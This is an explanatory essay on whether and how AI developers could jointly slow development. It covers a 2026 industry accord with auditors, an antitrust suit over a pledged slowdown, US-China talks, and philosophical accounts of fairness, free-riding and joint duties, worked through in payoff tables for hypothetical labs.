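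Trump called his AI "constitution" "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, show optimism and police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. By 31 December they are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out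 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord is a pledge with some inspection. It could give each company real assurance that the others are taking care, and it includes Meta, which had opposed a coordinated slowdown. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company develops new models, so an auditor could approve a company that is racing as fast as it can. The auditors also report to the company's own board, so their findings would reassure rivals only if the company published them or at least shared the conclusions. The accord sets no penalty for a company that fails its audit.

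### An agreement that may be illegal

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after the companies' leaders publicly endorsed slowing AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. They want an injunction and triple damages.

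The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes. They argue that the companies made their agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs object to assurance itself. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they accept that each company may slow down alone, but not that the companies may agree to do it together. One-way announcements are legally safer than an exchange of promises, but they worked much less well in Cooper's experiment. An assurance contract among the labs would be riskier still, because it would put the agreement in writing, and a court that found it illegal wouldn't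 enforce it.

The lawsuit also makes pledges more expensive, but an expensive pledge is good evidence of sincerity only if it costs an insincere company more than a sincere one. These companies face the same lawsuit whether or not they meant what they wrote, so the added expense doesn't show that they were sincere.

Antitrust lawyers have good reason to be cautious about mutual restraint. It can raise every company's payoff by making AI safer or by sparing them the expense of competing for customers, and an outsider can't tell which from the companies' eagerness to agree. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, one respondent said that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help.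 Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

Amodei had asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a later request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the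 task force that oversees the accord.

A law that set the pace would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree with one another, and the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for one. It could also carry penalties, which would make it useful even if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. So far the administration has resisted both the exemption and the law.

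### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can be sued for agreeing to slow down, but they have agreed on very little. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star (2026).

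By November Trump's tone had changed. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentions this.

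A hotline is useful once both countries have slowed down. Suppose a Chinese system then breaks into an American network by accident. American officials might take this as proof of a secret race and start racing themselves, and under the Trigger strategy neither side would ever hold back again. A quick explanation could prevent that, if the Americans believed it. But a hotline gives neither country a reason to slow down in the first place, and a rule about military decisions doesn't affect how fast either one develops AI.

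Without inspections, each government has to rely on its spies and on what it can observe from outside. Satellites can show the United States how many large data centres China is building, but not whether China would leave them idle if American labs slowed down, which the United States would need to know in an assurance game.

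## What does fairness ask of a developer in each game?

Suppose inspection or a law gives a developer good reason to expect its rivals to slow down. The developer still has to decide what it owes them if they do. One answer is the principle of fairness, which holds that those who accept the benefits of others' cooperation in a just scheme are obliged to do their share.

### Owing a share

In 1955, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart wrote that when people limit their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which Simmons quotes and examines in *The Principle of Fair Play* (1979). It applies to a just scheme that benefits everyone in it, requires some sacrifice from each and works only if nearly everyone cooperates. Someone who knows that the others will do their part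 can gain from the scheme without doing his own. If he has accepted its benefits, he has a duty not to take advantage of the others in this way.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls holds that a person has an obligation of fairness when the institution is just and he has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. Unlike the natural duty of justice, this obligation is owed to the particular people cooperating with him, and the rules of their scheme determine what he has to do.

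Both Hart and Rawls also assume that the scheme exists. People who merely agree that a scheme would be a good idea haven't yet given anything up, so nobody has benefited from their sacrifice.

Simmons doubts that fairness requires people to cooperate only when nearly everyone's cooperation is necessary. In his example, a neighbourhood bans watering lawns in the evening to maintain water pressure, although the pressure would hold if half the residents watered. The rule is inefficient, but a resident who waters while the others abstain still treats them unfairly. Simmons also thinks that what people owe should be proportional to what they get. If a common speed limit mostly benefited the lab in front, that lab would owe the most under it.

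Simmons's main concern is what counts as accepting a benefit. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer, the man has received a benefit but hasn't accepted it. Many public benefits, such as police patrols, are hard to avoid, and Simmons calls these "open". A person accepts an open benefit only if he takes it willingly, knows that it comes from other people's cooperation and thinks it worth what he must do in return. Robert Nozick had rejected the principle because it seemed to let people create obligations by forcing benefits on others. Simmons replies that the principle doesn't allow this, because it applies only to benefits that people accept.

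Acceptance doesn't require consent, however. Simmons imagines a man called Jones who opposes his neighbours' plan to dig a well and refuses to pay for it, but then takes water from it every night. Jones owes his share of the cost even though he never agreed to the plan.

A rival's restraint benefits a developer in two ways. It makes the world safer, which is an open benefit because the developer can't refuse it. It also gives the developer a chance to get ahead while the rival waits, and a developer that takes this chance is much like Jones at the well. So even by Simmons's strict standard, a developer could owe restraint under a slowdown it never agreed to. Hart, Rawls and Simmons weren't writing about AI, so applying the principle to developers, here and in the four cases below, is this reference's inference.

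### What makes free-riding unfair

In *Moral Free Riding*, Cullity (1995) asks what is wrong with free-riding when it harms nobody. His main example is a passenger who doesn't buy a ticket on a bus system that trusts people to pay. The bus would have run anyway, and the other passengers are no worse off. Cullity answers that she gives herself "objectionably preferential treatment" by exempting herself from a requirement while depending on other people to meet it.

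Cullity thinks this can be unfair even when people never asked for the benefit. He compares two cases. In one, elves repair the shoes a man leaves outside his door, then send him a bill, which he needn't pay. In the other, every fisherman on a lake except one agrees to stop polluting it and help clean it up. The last fisherman says he is simply going on as he always has. His pollution may be too slight to affect the fish, but Cullity thinks he treats the others unfairly.

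The two cases differ in what would happen if everyone had to meet similar demands. Commerce would become hopelessly inefficient if people had to pay for every unsolicited service that was worth its price. But if everyone had to make a fair sacrifice to preserve something they all lived on, they would be better off. Cullity concludes that someone who benefits from a scheme and won't do her part is being unfair if three conditions hold:

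- What she gains from others' participation is greater than the cost of doing her own part.
- Treating all similar demands as obligatory wouldn't make practically everyone worse off.
- Her refusal isn't a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

The last condition bears on the lawsuit over the September statements. If the plaintiffs are right that a joint slowdown would cheat customers, a lab that broke it in protest wouldn't be treating its partners unfairly. But a lab that broke it quietly to get ahead still would be, just as Cullity says even gangsters can free-ride on their own extortion rackets.

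People who side with Nozick say the passenger is unfair only because she took the ride, whereas the fisherman took nothing. Cullity asks why taking the ride matters. Her intention to take it can't be what makes her unfair, because passengers who pay have the same intention. An intention to take it without paying can't be the reason either, because she might have boarded meaning to pay and changed her mind when no conductor came. The remaining explanation is that she depends on others to pay and won't pay herself, which is true of the fisherman too. Cullity grants that taking and not paying might matter only in combination, but says his opponents would have to explain how. He seems right that they haven't, though this doesn't prove they couldn't.

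The fisherman resembles a lab that stays out of a slowdown and keeps to its old pace. Simmons would probably be more lenient towards that lab, judging by his example of Willie, who enjoys his neighbours' gardening but would rather live somewhere ugly than help. Simmons says Willie owes nothing because he doesn't think the benefit is worth the work. In this report's notation, Willie ranks P above R, as a player in Deadlock does. Cullity would excuse him too, provided Willie is right about his own interests.

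But a lab might prefer an open race only because it underestimates the danger. On Simmons's account, such a lab hasn't accepted the benefits of its rivals' restraint, so it owes them nothing. Cullity counts someone as a free-rider only if they know, or ought to know, that the benefit is worth contributing to. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may also disagree about whether a lab that won't slow down is being unfair.

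### Three developers and one rule

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have agreed to wait 60 days before using any new model in research on the next one. The rule applies equally to all three and doesn't harm outsiders. If all three wait, each gets a payoff of 4. If anyone races, those who wait get 0. A developer that races alone gets T, and if two or three race, each racer gets 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T is 5 and an assurance game if T is 3.

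In the prisoner's dilemma, if Birch and Cedar are waiting, Alder gets 4 by waiting and 5 by racing. The 5 is 3 more than Alder would get in an open race, and that whole gain comes from its rivals' restraint. The scheme exists, it is just, and Alder has taken advantage of it. Fairness therefore requires Alder to wait, even though it would get 1 more by racing. Racing would also be worse than dodging a bus fare, because Birch and Cedar would drop from 4 to 0 and could complain of harm as well as unfairness.

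If Birch and Cedar are racing, Alder gets 2 by racing and 0 by waiting. The agreement then benefits nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes free-riding from cases where nobody contributes and the group never produces the good. In those cases nobody benefits from others' contributions, so it is hard to see how anyone treats the others unfairly. Alder therefore has no duty of fair play to wait, although it may have other duties.

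The same holds if Cedar races and Birch waits alone. Suppose Birch's restraint helps the two racers, so that each gets 2.5 instead of 2. Alder gains 0.5 from Birch's restraint but would lose 2.5 by joining Birch. The loss exceeds the gain by 2, so Cullity's first condition isn't met, and Alder doesn't treat Birch unfairly by racing against Cedar.

Now let T be 3, which makes this an assurance game, and suppose Birch and Cedar are waiting and Alder is sure of it. Alder gets 4 by waiting and 3 by racing, so the fair choice is also the better one for Alder. If it races anyway, it may have overestimated the value of a lead or underestimated the danger, or it may not trust its rivals after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute because they can't bear to be taken advantage of, even when contributing would benefit them. A third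 explanation is that we have the payoffs wrong. Perhaps Alder's managers earn a large bonus for being first, so that T is really 5 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

When assurance is missing, Alder thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that both rivals will wait, so it races out of fear. If Birch and Cedar do the same, each gets 2 and nobody has exploited anybody. The outcome is the same when everyone races in the prisoner's dilemma, and again nobody has exploited anybody, because nobody is holding back.

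| Game | Birch and Cedar | Alder's payoffs | Does fairness require Alder to restrain? | If Alder races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | Race 5, restrain 4 | Yes, at a cost of 1 | It free-rides |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race 2, restrain 0 | No | It exploits nobody |
| Assurance game | Restrain, and Alder is sure of it | Race 3, restrain 4 | Yes, at no cost | It is mistaken or distrustful, or has other payoffs |
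| Assurance game | Race out of fear | Race 2, restrain 0 | No | It acts from fear and exploits nobody |

### Can a racer exploit others at its own expense?

In the assurance game, Alder gets 3 if it races while its rivals show restraint. That is 1 less than it would get by showing restraint too, but 1 more than it would get if they also raced. It therefore gains from their restraint while refusing to restrain itself.

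If Rousseau's hunter leaves, he gets the same payoff whether the others stay or leave too (T equals P). He lets them down by leaving, but he gains nothing from their effort. AI developers are seldom in this position.

In the strict sense, free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint and gaining by not restraining oneself. Alder benefits from others' restraint but would have done better to follow the rule, so it may seem odd to accuse it of free-riding. Preferential treatment is also a strange name for a choice that leaves Alder worse off.

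But suppose a passenger dodges a $2 fare even though every ticket comes with a voucher for a $3 coffee. She would have been a dollar better off paying. Most people would think her foolish, but they would probably still say she owed the fare.

Cullity's first condition supports this. Alder gains T − P from its rivals' restraint and would lose T − R by restraining itself. The gain minus the loss is R − P, which doesn't depend on T. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder gains 3 from its rivals' restraint and would lose 1 by restraining itself. In the assurance game, it gains 1 from their restraint and would gain another 1 by restraining itself. The net gain is 2 in both games. Rawls's 1964 version also requires only that someone who doesn't cooperate can "share a gain from the scheme".

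So T being above P seems enough for Alder to wrong its rivals by racing, provided that the scheme is in force and Alder knows they are keeping to it. This is this reference's own conclusion, since none of these philosophers discusses the assurance game in these terms. Raising T from 3.9 to 4.1 turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but Alder's gain from its rivals' restraint rises only from 1.9 to 2.1, and each rival still loses 4. It is hard to believe that such a small change determines whether racing treats them unfairly. The change does mean that Alder now has to give something up to be fair, which it didn't in the assurance game.

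Whether a developer raced out of fear matters more to fairness than which game it was playing. If Alder had good reason to think that its rivals, Birch and Cedar, were racing, it wasn't counting on their restraint, even if they were in fact waiting. Alder is then like the passenger who boarded the bus meaning to pay. When evaluators report that Birch and Cedar waited, Alder has to decide whether to keep its lead.

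By then the payoffs may have changed. At the outset, shared restraint was worth more to Alder than a race it might win, but a lead it already holds could be worth more than either. A developer that raced out of fear in an assurance game may therefore end up in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where fairness requires it to give up a real advantage.

### Who should pay for assurance?

Even in an assurance game, somebody has to create trust. Bringing in evaluators costs money and means giving up some secrecy, and the first developer to slow down risks being the only one that does. Each developer would rather its rivals took on these burdens.

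Suppose all three developers race without inspection and get 2 each, while a working inspectorate would let them all show restraint and get 4 each. Each developer can contribute 1 to the inspectorate, and each contribution adds 1/3 to the chance that it will work. So a contribution raises every developer's expected payoff by 2/3, but the contributor gives up 1.

| Rivals who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for not contributing |
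|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.67 | 2 |
| One | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Both | 3 | 3.33 |

Each of the three developers does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, yet all three would prefer the 3 each they get if everyone contributes to the 2 each they get if no one does. Supplying assurance is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even though the developers who need it are in an assurance game. A developer can sincerely intend to slow down if the others do and still free-ride on the work of finding out whether they will.

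The problem changes with the number of contributions the inspectorate needs. If it needed all three, each developer would contribute if it were sure that the others would, since 3 is more than 2. Paying for assurance would then be an assurance game itself. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand people can't because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A handful of developers are more like the two neighbours. If a single contribution were enough, the game would be more like Chicken, with each developer waiting for someone else to pay.

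Splitting the cost of inspection equally may not be fair. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 more than an open race to Alder, 2 more to Birch and 1 more to Cedar, and that inspection costs 3 in total.

| Developer | Gain from restraint | Left after equal shares | Left after proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Birch | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the shares are equal, Cedar gains nothing, so under Cullity's first condition it could refuse without being unfair. Simmons's proportional rule would give Alder a share of 1.5, Birch 1 and Cedar 0.5, so each would keep half its gain. Rawls similarly thinks that people who are better placed and have advanced their aims within a just scheme are likely to have stronger obligations to it. But a proportional rule gives each developer a reason to understate what it would gain.

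The risk of going first is harder to divide than a bill, though developers could take turns. Anthropic let in embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If he had promised nothing, OpenAI probably would not have owed Anthropic anything for that step alone under Cullity's second condition. If any lab could oblige its rivals to copy whatever precautions it took, each would choose precautions that were easy for itself and burdensome for the others.

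OpenAI would owe more if it used reports from Anthropic's evaluators to decide its own pace, because it would then depend on a kind of access that it refused to give. It would also owe more if hosting evaluators became standard practice in the industry. Cullity imagines a town where leaving shoes outside the door is the accepted way to ask for a repair. A newcomer who leaves his shoes out should pay the bill, even if he didn't know the custom.

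None of this would give the labs that had waited a right to punish one that hadn't. Cullity's fishermen can call the last man unfair, but if anyone is to use force against him, it should be the police, because everyone would be worse off if people enforced their own complaints. The United States and China have no police force over them that could do this.

### A precedent in climate policy

Arguments about climate change have gone through many of the same stages. Ortmann and Veit remark in *Theory Roulette* that theorists have modelled climate change as a tragedy of the commons, or a prisoner's dilemma, so often that it is now a standard example. In *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, DeCanio and Fremstad (2013) checked how many other games would fit.

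They began with all 144 games in which two countries each choose to abate or pollute and rank the four outcomes without ties. They kept those in which both countries prefer mutual abatement to mutual pollution and each does better when the other abates, which in the notation used here means R above P, R above S and T above P. Five rankings of the payoffs meet these conditions, and pairing each country's five with the other's gives 25 games.

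| Games | Number | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 8 | Both abate |
| Prisoner's dilemma and two like it | 3 | Both pollute |
| Assurance game | 1 | Both abate or both pollute |
| Chicken and four like it | 5 | One abates and the other pollutes |
| "Unhappy" games | 6 | One abates and the other pollutes |
| Cycle | 2 | None, unless countries choose at random |

The comparison of Alder's four cases assumes that all the developers have the same preferences, so it leaves out the two games grouped with the prisoner's dilemma. In these games, one country has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of an assurance game. The second country pollutes because it is sure that the first will. Better information wouldn't help it, and it exploits nobody by polluting too. It is in the same position as the believer who knows that its rival is a sceptic about the danger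 of AI.

DeCanio and Fremstad argue that whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on how dangerous they think climate change is. If they see a real chance that it will threaten civilisation, mutual abatement is the best outcome for each of them, and they are in an assurance game. If they care more about getting ahead of their rivals than about survival, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. DeCanio and Fremstad also think fairness could help countries in an assurance game settle on mutual abatement, because each has to believe that the others will accept the terms, and countries are more likely to accept terms that seem fair.

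Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi, in *Coordination games vs prisoner's dilemma in sustainability games*, reply that if this were right, climate talks wouldn't fail so often, because each country could credibly announce that it would cooperate and the others would have no reason to fear that it would cheat. This inference is hasty, because Aumann's argument about promises applies to countries as well as to AI labs.

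Their other objection is stronger. Polluting is profitable now and the damage comes later, so a government that cares mainly about the next few years may still be in a prisoner's dilemma even if it accepts all the science. The same could be true of a lab that expects profits this year and danger in five years.

They also found that a worsening climate can make cooperation harder. Once the damage is so bad that a country would abate even if its rival polluted, nobody will believe its threat to follow the Trigger strategy and punish cheating by polluting for ever. A lab that threatens to resume racing unless its rivals slow down would have the same problem if it came to think that racing was too dangerous in any circumstances.

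Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, describes climate change as a convergence of global, intergenerational and theoretical problems that makes people vulnerable to moral corruption. He had argued earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the prisoner's dilemma can misdescribe the problem. The model assumes that the parties end up worse off if they all fail to cooperate. This may be true of countries, which last for centuries. But people who are old and rich now will leave most of the harm to people who are young or not yet born, and those people can later do the same to their successors. A generation that fails to cut emissions therefore doesn't suffer from its own failure.

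This reference extends Gardiner's argument to AI developers, who could be in a similar position if their leaders and investors took most of the gains while the public bore most of the danger. The leaders might then prefer an open race to mutual restraint, which would put them in Deadlock, where none of them free-rides on the others. They could treat one another fairly and still wrong everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Easter Islanders, who used up their island's resources in a popular but disputed story. If the story were true, the people who overused those resources would have had no complaint against one another, but the last generation would have had one against all of them.

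## If assurance is missing, does the duty of restraint lapse?

When Birch and Cedar are racing, Alder doesn't take advantage of anyone by racing too, so fairness doesn't require it to hold back. But Alder may still have other duties to its rivals or to everyone outside the race.

A developer in this position might have any of three duties. An assurance-conditioned duty requires it to restrain itself only if it has sufficient reason to expect its rivals to do the same. A duty of readiness requires it to be prepared to restrain itself if its rivals are, to tell them so, and to help create the assurance they all need. An unconditional duty requires it to restrain itself whatever its rivals do.

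### How two developers can both comply and both race

Suppose A and B are in the assurance game where R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. Each should restrain if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will, but each is only 30% sure. A duty conditioned on assurance therefore does not require either to restrain. Both race and get 2 instead of 4, and neither has violated the duty. This can continue indefinitely, because each sees the other racing and so gains no reason to expect restraint next time.

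Under a duty of readiness, each developer must be prepared to restrain itself. If both are prepared and each learns this about the other, they have the assurance they lacked. An unconditional duty of restraint would also provide that assurance, but it would leave a developer much worse off if its rival kept racing.

If A is ready to restrain only once B has done so, and B only once A has, both can be sincere and still wait forever. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, takes a solution from the philosopher Robert Goodin: A must also be prepared to restrain on learning that B would restrain if A did. If B is prepared to do the same, neither has to wait for the other to go first.

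### Can everyone's unwillingness excuse everyone?

Goodin (2012) argues in *Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?* that nobody escapes a duty merely by being unwilling to do it. But if you all ought to do something together and the others won't play their necessary part, their unwillingness excuses you, provided you would have played yours if they had. If nobody is willing, they can't all excuse one another.

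Aas uses a towing company to illustrate the problem. The driver needn't hitch up a car if the owner hasn't provided anywhere to take it. But suppose none of the staff cares about the job, and nobody checks whether the others would work if he did. If each had to work only when the others were working, none of them would be violating a duty, a conclusion Aas thinks is ridiculous.

The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar point about selfishness. In his example, Bill asks whether his selfishness exempts him from a requirement to be less selfish, and the answer is no. Nina and Kim are in line behind him with the same question, and the line may include every human being. The answer is no for each of them, however long the line is.

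Suppose A and B each say they race because the other would never slow down, and both are right about the other. If A would race even against a restrained rival, B's unwillingness makes no difference to what A does, so it can't excuse A. The same goes for B. Both fail in the duty of readiness, though neither exploits the other.

Goodin's argument assumes that there is something all the developers ought to do. A developer can deny this if it thinks a slowdown would cause more deaths, by delaying medical advances, than it would prevent, and then it has nothing to be excused from. But a developer whose chief executive has publicly called for a slowdown can't easily deny that it ought to slow down.

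Each party must also stay ready to do its part when it is unsure whether the others will do theirs. Aas imagines the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, who can remove him only by assassinating him together. They are under surveillance, so they can't plan it, and a guard who started without support would suffer horribly. No guard can be confident that the others would join in, or that they wouldn't. Aas thinks a guard who would act if he became sure enough of the others has met his obligation, while a guard who still wouldn't act has failed in his, even though both now have the same reasonable doubts.

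If people can't tell that others are willing to act, they may have to remove whatever prevents them from finding out. Aas considers whether the German army had an obligation to assassinate Hitler. Holly Lawford-Smith had argued that it didn't, because too few officers could safely signal that they would take part in a plot. Aas replies that the answer depends on whether the officers could have removed the obstacles to signalling. If a code of honour stopped them from lying to the secret police, for instance, they might have had to give it up, unless the attempt would have been too dangerous or wrong for some other reason.

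AI developers have much safer ways to signal. The lawsuit over the September statements may make them nervous about exchanging promises, but they can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, or ask Congress for a law that binds them all. A developer that says antitrust law prevents coordination, but has tried neither, has a weak claim that it couldn't reach its rivals.

*Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) describes passers-by who found a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car. They tried a couple of times with too few people before eight of them lifted it. No passer-by could have lifted the car alone, but Schwenkenbecher thinks each had a duty to find out whether they could do it together. If they couldn't yet, each should have tried to make it possible or helped in some other way. Developers have less reason than the passers-by to begin before enough others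 have joined them, because the passers-by lose little by pushing at a car, while a lab that slows down alone may lose its position.

### Whiff and Poof

People with no conflict of interest can face the same gap. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. The numbers give the value of each outcome for the world as a whole.

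| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Act-utilitarianism tells each person to do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff produces a value of 6 by not pushing and 0 by pushing, so he is right not to push. The same is true of Poof if Whiff doesn't push. Each does the best he can given what the other does, but together they produce 6 when they could have produced 10 by both pushing.

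In the notation used here, R is 10, P is 6, and T and S are both 0, which makes this an assurance game with a threshold of 37.5%. Neither player can gain by exploiting the other, so fairness has nothing to do with their failure. Regan's diagnosis is that when everyone follows act-utilitarianism, the best result is always possible but not guaranteed.

An obvious reply is that two sensible people would both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made much the same argument about a similar example. He reasoned that rational people of goodwill who know this about each other will act as if they had made a plan. Regan accepts that they should push, but denies that act-utilitarianism requires them to. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, then under act-utilitarianism Whiff shouldn't push either. Macintosh made a similar objection to Sen.

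Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, adds the step of identifying the others who are willing and able to cooperate. Each person should then do his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, the best plan is for both to push, but if Poof isn't, Whiff shouldn't push, as the essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains.

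So Regan wouldn't ask a developer to slow down alone when that would do no good, but he would ask it to find out who else is willing to slow down before it decides to race. A developer that looks only at what its rivals are doing now has skipped this step, because some rivals may be racing out of fear rather than greed, and those might be willing to slow down.

The willing developers may also have better options than full restraint or an all-out race. Suppose three of five are willing and the other two will race regardless. If the three are ahead, they might slow down as much as their lead allows. If they aren't, they might keep up with the racers while sharing their safety research and inspecting one another. They would then be ready to slow down together if the other two changed their minds.

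### Doing more because others do less

The duty of readiness leaves open how much a willing developer should sacrifice when others refuse. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that utilitarianism makes unfair demands on those who comply when others don't. Murphy treats beneficence, the duty to help others, as a shared responsibility, so each person has to do no more than they would have to if everyone else did their part.

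Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, test this with a case adapted from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and each of ten adults on the shore could save them all. Nine adults walk away. Murphy's principle requires the one who stays to save only one child, although Murphy allows that the principle may not apply to some emergencies. Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that fixing each person's share at one moment is arbitrary. If the adults arrive one by one, nobody can say when to count them. It seems more natural to divide the task again whenever somebody leaves.

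Anja Karnein argues that people do have a duty to take up the slack, even though it is unfair that they must. What the remaining adult owes the children is a separate question from how the adults should treat each other. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees, and adds that those who walk away wrong both the children they fail to save and the adult who has to do their share. That adult may have a claim to compensation, but being wronged does not give them a reason to let the other children drown.

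The difference between Murphy's principle and Karnein's view can be large for a developer. Suppose five developers each add 3 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of 15%. Everyone agrees that the total should be 10%, so each should cut its own contribution by 1 point, but three refuse. If the other two still cut theirs by 1 point each, as Murphy's principle suggests, the risk falls only to 13%. Reaching 10% would take cuts of 2.5 points each, which might mean almost stopping development. Karnein's view could require that if the burden on the two was reasonable, and the three that refused would then owe them something.

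This works only if each racer adds its own danger. If one racer is as dangerous as five, the two willing developers can't make up for the others by holding back, however much they give up. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside the corresponding version of the pond, in which saving even one child takes all ten adults. Karnein's view therefore doesn't always require a developer to hold back alone. It may require the developer to take up the slack in other ways, such as paying more than its share for inspection or safety research.

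Murphy's view doesn't excuse a developer from readiness either. If everyone complied, each developer would let in evaluators and tell the others what it was prepared to do. Both are part of its fair share, so it owes them even when its rivals race.

Finley also answers an excuse that developers could use. Six children are drowning, and three equally good swimmers could save two each, though none can save more than three. One swimmer saves three, while Smith and Jones do nothing. Smith points out that if he alone had helped, the first swimmer would still have had to save three, so he added nothing to her burden. Jones says the same. Finley replies that each of them still contributed to it, just as everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory even if no single vote decides it. Two labs could likewise each say that its own restraint would have been useless because the other was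 racing. Finley's reply suggests that both would share the blame.

### What a developer should know before claiming the exemption

Lawford-Smith would exempt people from doing their part if they reasonably believed that not enough others would do theirs. Aas thinks reasonable uncertainty can be enough, since Caligula's guards couldn't be confident either way. Aas also thinks that how sure a person must be that others will join in depends on what would happen if he acted and they didn't.

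If the assurance threshold q* is 0.52, restraint is the worse choice for a developer once it is more than 48% sure that its rival will race. If q* is 0.14, the developer has to be more than 86% sure. In the model used earlier, these are the thresholds when a catastrophe would be 5 and 20 times as bad for the developer, respectively, as a safe win would be good. So the worse a developer says a catastrophe would be, the stronger the evidence it needs that its rival will race before it can justify racing itself.

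Take the case where q* is 0.52, and suppose A's confidence in B is 0.4. A could offer to let in evaluators who would report to B. A expects this to raise the probability of B's restraint to 0.6, because B is racing partly out of fear of A. A's expected payoffs are then:

| | Confidence 0.4 | Confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | −0.25 | 0 |
| **A races** | −0.155 | −0.07 |

At 0.4, A does better by racing. An assurance-conditioned duty does not require it to restrain, and an unconditional duty would lower its payoff by 0.095 on average. But if A makes the offer and then restrains, its expected payoff rises from −0.155 to 0. Making the offer is therefore in A's self-interest unless the burden of making it exceeds 0.155, or about 15% of the value of a safe win. A may truthfully say that it doubts B, but until it has made the offer, it cannot truthfully claim that it has no way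 to reduce that doubt.

An offer can raise A's confidence in this way only if it changes what B is likely to do. If it merely revealed B's existing plans, A couldn't know in advance that those plans would be reassuring. B's answer is also evidence of what B will do. If B turns the offer down without a good reason, A should become less confident in B and has a much better claim to the exemption.

An offer that raised A's confidence only to 0.5 would leave A just below the threshold. A could then fairly keep racing, but it would have to tell B that it was doing so. Otherwise B might hold back because it believed the offer, and A would be exploiting the trust it had created.

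A developer may also have caused the distrust it complains of. Suppose B speeds up after A releases a model that A had promised to hold back. B's conduct is then partly a response to A's, and is weaker evidence of how B would treat a rival that kept its word. A's fault doesn't make lone restraint any safer, because if A's confidence is 0.4, the odds are the same whoever is to blame. But A should do more to repair the damage, and has more reason to take on the burden of inspection than to insist that B be inspected first.

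Refusing inspection weakens the claim further. Goodin has argued in a talk that we have a duty to let others do their duty, even though we have no general duty to help them do it. We owe this mainly to the people their duty protects. If B would slow down once it could check on A, then A's refusal keeps B from doing its duty. On Goodin's view, A would be wronging the public more than it wrongs B.

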